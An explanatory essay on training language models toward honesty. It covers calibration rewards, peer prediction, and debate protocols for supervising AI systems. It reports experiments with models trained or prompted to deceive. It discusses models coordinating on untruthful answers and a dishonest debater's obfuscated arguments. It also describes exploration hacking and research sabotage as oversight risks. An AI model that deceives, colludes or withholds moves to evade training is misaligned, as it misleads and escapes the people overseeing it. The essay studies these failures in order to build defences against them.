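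The gradient never quite disappears, so this simple learner would eventually become honest, but how long that takes depends on where it starts. If it starts by stating 50% in 0.2% of its responses, it needs about nine times as many steps to state 50% in half of its responses as it does when starting from 2%. Real training is also noisier than this calculation. Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question during training. If each has a 2% chance of stating 50%, there is only a 15% chance that any of them will.

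The auction programs that used multiplicative weights avoided this difficulty because they also learned from bids they had not made. They got stuck only when all their bids earned the same amount. Here the honest value earns strictly more, but the model may still take a very long time to learn it.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell during training but its discrimination did not improve. This can happen if the model replaces its usual high confidence with a lower value on easy and hard questions alike, like the forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time. The trained model did adjust its confidence a little to difficulty. Its average confidence was 9.7% lower on the harder MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, while its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

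RLCR does better in the final comparison. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, the trained model had a discrimination score of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original. That is hard to reconcile with the flat curve during training, so the claim that RLCR merely shifts confidence up or down seems too strong. There is better evidence that the trained model's confidence responds too little to difficulty.

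### Supervised training before the reward

If the model rarely states the right confidence, developers can show it examples first. Wang and colleagues do this with CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For each question, they sample 50 answers from the model and measure how often they are right. An answer's target confidence is halfway between that success rate and 100% if the answer is right, or halfway between that rate and 0% if it is wrong.

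For example, if the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 60%. The right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones a target of 30%. These targets average 60% over the 50 attempts, so a model does best to state 60% if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and to state higher confidence in the right ones if it can.

The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. To keep it from learning to state only extreme confidence levels, Wang and colleagues selected equal numbers of examples for each target value. They also trained it on reasoning only from correct answers, so that it would learn to state low confidence in wrong answers without learning to imitate them.

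Starting from this stage reduced RLCR's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Four other reinforcement learning methods improved too. On average, accuracy rose by more than a percentage point in both areas.

CalibSFT makes the model's stated confidence values more varied, but it also teaches the model which values are appropriate, so its success doesn't prove that a lack of variety was the original problem. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT had a calibration error of 0.142 on mathematics, about the same as RLCR alone. Its discrimination on other subjects was worse than the original model's (0.61 compared with 0.66), but adding RLCR raised it to 0.71, so the two kinds of training seem to contribute different things.

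Supervised training can also have side effects. Before training on mathematics, the developers of RLCR tried a lighter version with 500 examples in which another model analysed the uncertainty in an answer but gave no confidence figure. Calibration error on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy there dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. In its responses, the model often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the space for its final answer. A sentence in the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

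### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues instead attribute the problem to training for accuracy and calibration at the same time. They argue that these two goals conflict when a model is overconfident.

Suppose a model gives a right answer with 95% confidence half the time and a wrong one with 85% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. Training for accuracy makes the right answer more frequent, which raises average confidence because the model is more confident in that answer. Training for calibration should lower average confidence, but if the confidence attached to each answer stays fixed, it can do that only by making the wrong answer more frequent. Ma and colleagues prove that the accuracy and calibration gradients conflict whenever a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong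 ones.

Their proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, which makes the conflict look worse than it is. If the right answer in the example rises from 50% to 60% of responses, average confidence rises from 90% to 91%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31. The RLCR reward reflects this because it scores each answer separately. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. At 95%, the difference is 1.9, compared with 1 under the correctness reward, so the Brier part gives an overconfident model a stronger incentive to be right. It weakens that incentive only when stated confidence is below 50%. At 10%, for example, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. RLCR could therefore hold back learning on hard questions, but mostly after the model has become honest about them.

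Ma and colleagues found a loss of accuracy in practice. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR solved 32.8% of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for a model trained on correctness, a difference of about two problems. RLCR was slightly more accurate on MATH-500. Over five sets of mathematics problems, it averaged 56.5%, while the correctness-trained model averaged 57.4% when it had to state its confidence and 60.4% when the researchers inferred its confidence from its token probabilities. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

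Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and separately rewards the confidence figure for being close to a mixture of the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of the particular answer. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems with a calibration error of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. When they applied both rewards to the whole response instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled.

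DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper. It penalizes the absolute distance from the target, which encourages exaggeration, as it did for the weather forecaster. Suppose a model succeeds on a question 70% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right. With equal weight on the two parts of the mixture, the targets are 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, and the model would do best by always stating 85%. DCPO still gave slightly better results here than a reward with a stronger guarantee, perhaps because averaging over several answers makes the training signal less noisy.

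Other experiments don't support separation as a general solution. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with RLCR and with DCPO, and found that RLCR was slightly more accurate on mathematics than either DCPO or training on correctness alone. DCPO had a lower calibration error than RLCR on mathematics (0.122 compared with 0.145), but a slightly higher error on other subjects and worse discrimination in both areas. CalibSFT improved both methods, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that the main obstacle is a lack of variety in stated confidence.

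*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested another form of separation, in which a model already trained for correctness received the Brier reward only for its analysis and confidence figure. This preserved accuracy but left a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for the combined reward. Applying the Brier reward to the whole response reduced accuracy to zero. Separation is therefore useful when the reward would otherwise encourage deliberate mistakes, but the case for it is much weaker when the reward gives no such incentive.

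### A threshold that models ignored

The training algorithm can also keep part of a well-designed reward from affecting the model. Before Wu and colleagues averaged over risk thresholds, they tried stating a threshold t in each prompt. A right answer scored 1, declining scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t), so a model that knew its chance of being right would answer only when that chance exceeded t. After training, the model declined about equally often whatever the threshold. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once. Other researchers argued that a single model lacked the capacity to handle every level of risk.

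*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler cause in the widely used training algorithm GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses in a group of eight decline to answer and four are wrong. Each wrong answer loses 0.11 points at a threshold of 10% and 9 points at a threshold of 90%. After GRPO's adjustment, the wrong answers count as −1 and the responses that decline count as +1 in both cases, so training pushes the model equally hard toward declining whatever the threshold.

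The threshold affects the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore dropped the division by the standard deviation, which was also left out of the RLCR experiments and those by Tan and colleagues. Without it, the huge penalties at high thresholds could dominate training, so He and colleagues gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds. This keeps training stable without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than refusing.

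With these changes, a single model with 4 billion parameters learned to follow the threshold, so a lack of capacity can't explain the earlier failure. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That was still below the 90% accuracy that the highest threshold called for.

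## Language models scored by how well their answers predict others

Rewarding honest confidence requires someone to know the right answer. Peer prediction schemes need no answer key because they reward participants according to how their answers relate to one another's. Researchers developed these schemes for tasks such as product reviews and peer grading. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied them to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Like proponents of debate between AI systems, they hoped to supervise models whose answers people can't check.

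### Paying for a useful answer

Their scheme adapts one by Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*. A source and a target each answer a question. An expert predicts the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it. The source earns the improvement in the expert's logarithmic score:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

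Suppose a source and a target answer yes-or-no questions. Each believes "yes" half the time, and their beliefs agree on 80% of questions. The expert's predictions use these rates, so it gives the target's answer a 50% chance at first. Given the source's answer, it puts the chance of a matching answer at 80%. If the answers match, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If they don't, it earns ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The table shows the source's average score when the target is honest and the expert's predictions assume honesty.

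| Source's behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Says what it believes | 0.19 |
| Always says yes | −0.22 |
| Says the opposite of what it believes | −0.64 |

### What the honesty theorem covers

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning the participants and the expert hold the same correct beliefs about how the answers are related. Under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score.

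The proof that honesty is an equilibrium relies on the logarithmic score being proper. The source's answer determines the expert's forecast about the target. An honest answer leads to a forecast that matches the source's own belief, so no other forecast has a better expected score.

The proof compares equilibria using the fact that a source's average score in equilibrium equals the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much one report helps predict the other. No rule for turning beliefs into reports can raise this score above its level under truthful reporting. If everyone always says yes and the expert expects this, neither report helps predict the other and the score is zero.

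But if both participants always say the opposite of what they believe, and the expert knows it, they each score 0.19, the same as when they are honest. Schoenebeck and Yu point out that a scheme that uses no outside information about the participants can't score honesty higher than this kind of relabelling.

According to the theorem, honesty also gives the expert its highest payoff, but the proof covers only the participants. The expert receives the sum of the logarithmic scores of its two predictions. In the example, this sum averages −1.19 when participants are honest and 0 when everyone predictably says yes. Schoenebeck and Yu's original scheme subtracts three times the first prediction's score from the source's payoff, which makes the total payoff to everyone highest under honesty. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to get more stable scores. This doesn't affect their experiments,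 where the expert is a fixed model that receives no payoff, but it would matter if developers trained the expert too.

### An expert with the wrong probabilities

A puzzle from Qiu and colleagues' talk about the work shows why the expert's beliefs matter. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate? Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. The question appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American university admissions test, and even the examiners got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer can guess that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4. The intuition behind peer prediction is that better-informed people can predict the answers of less-informed people, but not the reverse.

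However, a source gives only its answer, not that prediction, and the expert has to draw the right inference from it. Suppose a source has worked out that the answer is 4 and that the target has a 70% chance of saying 3. An expert that doesn't account for the trap uses the probabilities from the earlier example, so when the source answers 4, the expert gives the target an 80% chance of saying 4. The source's expected score is then −0.50 for answering 4 and 0.05 for answering 3. If the expert used the correct probabilities, honesty would again be the source's best choice.

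Scoring answers by how well they predict others requires knowledge of how the answers relate. Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, study schemes that collect only an answer from each participant and use almost no information about the participants' beliefs. Such schemes can't make everyone truthful. The smallest achievable number of dishonest reports grows with the logarithm of the number of participants, so it would roughly double between a thousand participants and a million.

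Qiu and colleagues' second theorem allows participants and experts to have different priors, provided that they all draw them independently from the same population. If there are enough of both, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. With n participants, m experts and |A| possible answers, this holds with probability 1 − δ if

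m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I₀ limits how strongly any prior links two participants' answers, and L₀ limits how much priors can differ. For four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The proof refers to a requirement that grows with 1/ε², which would be larger. The theorem requires averaging the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. It doesn't show that the honest equilibrium scores higher than other equilibria.

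### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues used far fewer models in their training experiment. They had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) answer questions in their own words, and prompted one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M (135 million parameters). They drew the questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects and used the known answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

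The expert read three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question and the source's answer to it. A program calculated the probability that the expert would write the target's exact answer, then repeated the calculation without the source's answers. In one example, a participant's response to a law question lowered the log-probability of another participant's response from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first response scored −16.4.

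Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they trained it on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The original model's accuracy was 50.8%. The table shows the results after 6,400 steps of repair.

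| Deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Training worked less well on pairs chosen by a model judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10, even when the judge was Mistral-7B. Peer prediction had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method can restore lost truthfulness, but not that it can teach a model new truths.

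### Weak experts and model judges

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to tell honest participants from deceptive ones. They prompted copies of the same model to be honest or deceptive and varied the size of the expert. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. They also found this pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

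Small experts had a less consistent advantage in individual comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it had 7 billion.

Another test measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the table shows the results.

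| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute values. Peer prediction is the better choice when only a very weak supervisor is available. A developer with a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to use it as a judge than for peer prediction, at least with participants of these sizes.

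Qiu and colleagues explain the success of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on an informant's testimony, so a lie does more damage to the juror's predictions and brings the informant a larger penalty than it would with a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. This could explain why scores become less informative as the expert improves, but not why higher scores went with wrong answers with the largest expert.

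### When deceivers are not outnumbered

Three of the four participants in the training experiment were honest, so their answers may have scored well just because they resembled one another. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weaker experts still did better in both cases, so similarity to a majority can't be the whole explanation.

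The number of deceivers did matter with a stronger expert. When Mistral-7B was the expert for four Llama models, the honest models scored higher than the deceivers if there was one deceiver, but lower if there were two or three. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher with one or two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. For this smaller expert, Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have got by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. Honesty scored higher overall, even with three deceivers. This comparison is closer to the equilibrium theorem because it is between one participant's options, not between different participants.

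None of these experiments trained the participants on their scores until their behaviour stopped changing. The repair used a fixed set of ranked answers, so the participants that wrote them could not learn which answers the expert overrated. The results show that the rankings contained useful information about truth and that a model could learn from it. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to optimisation pressure, but testing that would require repeatedly training models on the scores of their own new answers.

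### Can learners find the honest equilibrium?

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies this question mathematically for a simpler scheme. Two participants receive a stream of yes-or-no tasks. In each round, a participant gains a point if its report matches the other's on the same task, and loses a point if its report matches the other's on the previous task. Each can report truthfully, reverse its answers, always say yes or always say no.

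No-regret learning does not guarantee truthful reports here, just as it did not guarantee truthful bids in auctions. Feng and colleagues prove that, for any scheme that bases payments on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret learners never become truthful. Such learners can follow a sequence of reports chosen in advance, without looking at the tasks, and still have no regret.

Learners that choose according to each option's total payoff so far do better. A participant that always says yes gains a point whenever the other says yes and loses it in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for truth and reversal always add up to zero. If one participant mostly tells the truth while the other mostly reverses, both lose points on average and eventually change their choices. Once both strongly favour truth, or both strongly favour reversal, that option keeps earning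 more than the rest, and they choose it more and more often.

Feng and colleagues prove that these learners end up either both truthful or both reversing their answers. The proof assumes that matching answers are more common than mismatches and that the learners abandon inferior options quickly enough. Feng and colleagues added the second assumption in a revision, after a reader found a problem in the 2022 proof. Their simulations don't test the theorem, because the simulated tasks didn't satisfy the first assumption.

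The theorem covers learners that use multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. One of their options keeps earning more than the others, unlike in the second-price auction, where all of the losing bidder's bids earned nothing. But these learners choose among only four options and find out what each would have earned, while a language model can write an enormous number of answers and its training usually scores only those it produces. The model does have the advantage of starting much closer to truthful answers than to systematically reversed ones.

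### Agreement on something other than the truth

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains that in the original peer prediction scheme from 2005, some untruthful equilibria can pay more than the truthful one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers were shown what they could earn under such a scheme and quickly began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. Workers with no incentive to be truthful gave more truthful reports. A modified scoring rule can make truth the best-paid equilibrium, but only if participants have nothing else to coordinate on.

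Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that if participants have information in common besides the answers they are asked to report, no scheme that relies only on their reports, and has no prior knowledge of how their information is related, can guarantee that truth is the best equilibrium for everyone. For example, students grading essays can read them carefully or just look at their length. Suppose two students agree about quality on 80% of essays but always agree about which half of the essays are long. Under the logarithmic score, honest grades earn 0.19 on average. Grades based on length earn 0.69 if the expert expects them, and they take almost no effort. The honesty theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort.

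Language models could coordinate in this way without planning to. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, and an answer that repeats a common mistake helps an expert predict other answers that repeat it. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared errors could produce this pattern, but the experiments didn't identify the cause.

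The opposite problem arises when only one participant knows something. Stating it won't help the expert predict anyone else's answers, so the participant earns nothing for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large, varied group, so that collusion is harder and no participant can be sure that it alone knows a fact. They call these measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

Honesty can also fail because the permitted answers are too coarse. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who judge quality on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low". If "high" means above 0.7, a grader who judges an essay at 0.69 may do better to say "high" because others are likely to. Many schemes that guarantee truthfulness when graders have only two possible opinions no longer do so in this case.

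Gao and colleagues propose comparing some reports with a trusted evaluator's and giving a fixed reward for the rest. Suppose careful grading takes effort that a student values at 0.1 points, and earns 0.5 points more than grading by length when a teacher checks the essay. Honest, careful grading is then a dominant strategy if the teacher checks more than 20% of the essays. Adding peer prediction for the unchecked essays would not reduce the number of checks needed, and could increase it. If everyone else grades by length, a careful student loses the reward for agreeing with them, and the checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort.

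This remedy works only if participants can't tell which answers will be checked. A developer could mix questions with known answers into a language model's training, but a model that learned to recognise these questions could answer them honestly and still give the answers it expects from others on questions that nobody can check.

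## Debate between AI systems with limited computing power

Peer prediction can reward agreement on something other than the truth, because nobody checks the answers. Debate uses a human judge, who has to check only a small part of each question. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system, the proposer, answers a question, a second system, the critic, attacks the answer, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and reinforcement learning makes winning moves more likely.

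*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proposer that has written a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

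### Why honesty wins with unlimited computation

Suppose a claim is true only if ten smaller claims are all true. Each of those depends on ten more in the same way, and so on for six levels. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take a million judgements. In a debate, the critic picks one of the ten claims at each level, so the judge checks only the last one picked.

If the original claim is false, at least one of its ten parts is false, and that part in turn has at least one false part. A critic with unlimited computing power can keep picking false parts until it reaches a step that the judge will reject. If the claim is true, an honest proposer never has to assert anything false, so it wins whichever parts the critic picks.

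Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result relies on a critic that can work out which part of an argument is false. That may take far more computation than making the false argument did.

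### A false argument that nobody can refute

This problem arose in experiments with human debaters, and Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described it in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts, at least one of which is false, and neither debater can find the false part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know that it isn't prime, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show this without finding its factors. But there is no known efficient method for finding the factors.

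The proposer claims that the number is prime anyway, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and asserts that none contains a factor. The critic must pick a range, which the proposer divides into ten again. After about 600 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is a factor. The critic wins only if that number is one of the two primes. A critic that picks at random has about a 2 in 10⁶⁰⁰ chance of winning.

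The critic can honestly say that some range contains a factor but that it doesn't know which, and the rules don't let it win by saying this. It can only name a range that it has no particular reason to suspect, so it will almost certainly lose even though the proposer's claim is false. The judge can't fix this by ruling for the critic whenever nobody finds a flaw. If the number really were prime, an honest proposer could present the same ranges and the critic would again find nothing, so the judge couldn't tell the two debates apart.

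This is a computational limit. Such limits make some auctions safer because profitable lies are hard to compute, but here the lie is easy to compute and hard to refute.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered one solution, doubly-efficient debate, in 2024. The proposer has to write out the entire argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The critic can then check every step, so an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation to win, even against a much more powerful opponent. The false argument about the prime number fails because nobody could write out that many divisions.

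The drawback is that honest proposers have to write everything out too. In the example with six levels, the judge would still check only one step, but the proposer would have to supply all one million steps. A system that had changed a program would need to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. This loses the main advantage of the original game, which is that the debaters explore only the part of the argument they dispute.

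### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps that advantage by replacing the critic with an estimator. The prover still answers the question and splits its claim into parts. The estimator then states how likely each part is to be true. The prover chooses a part whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

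In the last round, the judge decides whether the chosen part is true. Let y be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let p be the estimator's probability. The prover gains, and the estimator loses,

s × (y − p)

where s is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it called it about right.

Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and calls 90% too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. It also gains nothing on average by calling 90% too high. The estimator can therefore honestly say that there is a flaw somewhere, the position that lost the earlier game, without being penalised for failing to find it.

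Payoffs in the earlier rounds depend on whether the estimator's probability for a claim is consistent with its probabilities for the parts. An estimator that rejected a true claim but accepted all its parts would lose points there. Each round puts more points at stake than the last, so an honest prover that catches the estimator in an error late can more than recover its earlier losses.

An honest prover still needs protection against an estimator that gives each true part a small chance of being false. Suppose a claim requires all of its 100 parts to be true, and they are. If an estimator is certain that exactly one part is false, and gives each a 1% chance of being that part, it gives the whole claim no chance of being true, although its estimate for each part is off by only one percentage point. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever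 each part's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. In this example, ρ is 100. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers corrected it in July 2026 by using each part's overall probability instead of its probability given the other parts.

With d levels, an honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer all its parts earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to

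(share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that often answers wrongly therefore earns less than it could have earned honestly. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the prover loses despite being right, so instability makes the method less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows eightfold with each additional part of a claim. For ten parts, the factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for claims with very few parts.

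The proof establishes that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find one. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent, correcting the probabilities wherever the prover could exploit a pattern in their errors. Developers can't carry out this procedure because every correction uses the true answers, which nobody has.

Training would also have to be extremely precise. For ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees that the prover is right at least 95% of the time only if neither side could gain more than about 0.0000024 by changing its strategy. The payoff in a single final round can be as large as 1. Like the binarized scoring rule, this game gives a learner little reason to correct a small departure from the best strategy.

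### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. The proposer splits its claim into parts and states whether each is true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers. If it is too sensitive, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks one part at random, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim the judge can check.

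Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support a certain statistical assumption. The proposer lists 66 that it says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 of the 99 do, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of its 66. A critic that knows nothing about the individual papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (slightly more than 1/4) of picking one that the proposer is wrong about.

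If the proposer instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one bad paper would overturn the claim, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The critic can show this from the numbers alone, so the proposer loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. The critic gives each part a weight of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight, summed over all parts, that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 mistakes to overturn the claim, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, one mistake overturns the claim, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ρ equals the ρ in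 their definition of stability.

The critic picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the mistaken parts have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. Over d levels, its chance of following a lie all the way to the judge is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching the lie at least once. By comparison, if each claim had 99 parts, checking the whole argument would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

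These rules exclude the false argument about the prime number. A claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10, because one mistake would overturn it. The proposer could lower the sensitivity to 2 by dividing the numbers into two ranges at a time. But it would then need about 2,000 levels, and the rules fix a much smaller number in advance.

### Stronger guarantees and their price

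Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The estimator that defeats a dishonest prover depends on how that prover behaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the estimator's strategy is always close to the best response.

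In the newer protocol, an honest proposer with a suitable argument wins whatever the critic does, and the critic's method of picking parts of the argument works whichever proposer it faces. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides and expect this to make training more stable. For the critic, the term is accurate only if the debate is repeated often enough, because in a single debate a critic that knew where the flaw was would do better to pick the flawed part.

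The new guarantee also holds for each question individually. Prover-estimator debate limits only the prover's average payoff over a range of questions, so a prover in equilibrium could still be wrong about a few of them, and the judge might not be able to tell which.

These improvements don't reduce the amount of checking. Li and colleagues prove that a protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d verdicts to reach the right answer with probability 1 − ε. This total includes the critic's questions as well as the judge's. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, the minimum is about 920. Some protocols in complexity theory avoid such limits by using the internal structure of what they consult, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement.

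The bound matters for training because a debater that lies but loses only one debate in 1,024 has little incentive to stop lying. Developers can strengthen the incentive by running many debates on each question, but this takes correspondingly more computation.

Some questions may have no stable argument. In a long mathematical proof every step has to be right, so ρ equals the number of parts at each level and a debate saves no work compared with checking the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical steps and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in much empirical science. A claim needs only one stable argument, but nobody has worked out in general which claims have one.

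### From a theorem to a trained model

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on this kind of training. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. The paper's hypothetical system does research inside an AI company, and the developer wants to rule out sabotage, such as false results.

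They require the debate protocol to have honesty and efficiency. Honesty means that when both debaters play their best strategies, neither could earn more by being dishonest. Efficiency means that this remains true for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training could reach such strategies.

Even with a proof of both, the developer would have to show that training had reached the honest equilibrium. If further training brings little improvement, the debaters' strategies have probably stabilized, but not necessarily at that equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training could find the right equilibrium in a realistic time. Fast methods exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. They also worry that some of a model's knowledge comes from patterns in many examples, and that expressing it step by step might require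 enormous arguments.

A capable model might also deliberately avoid certain moves, such as a strong counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training can't reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed test is to train the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the pair were probably already close to equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues know of no method that reliably rules out exploration hacking, which they call a major gap.

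The judge also has to be reliable, because debaters would learn to exploit its systematic mistakes, although random ones should average out during training. Buhl and colleagues also left open what evidence could show that real research questions are stable enough. The newer protocol lets a critic detect an unstable argument but doesn't make more questions stable. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, and they intend it only for uses where a few errors would do little harm.

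### What debaters learn in practice

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to argue about passages the judge couldn't read, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Other work from 2024 found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge could see everything.

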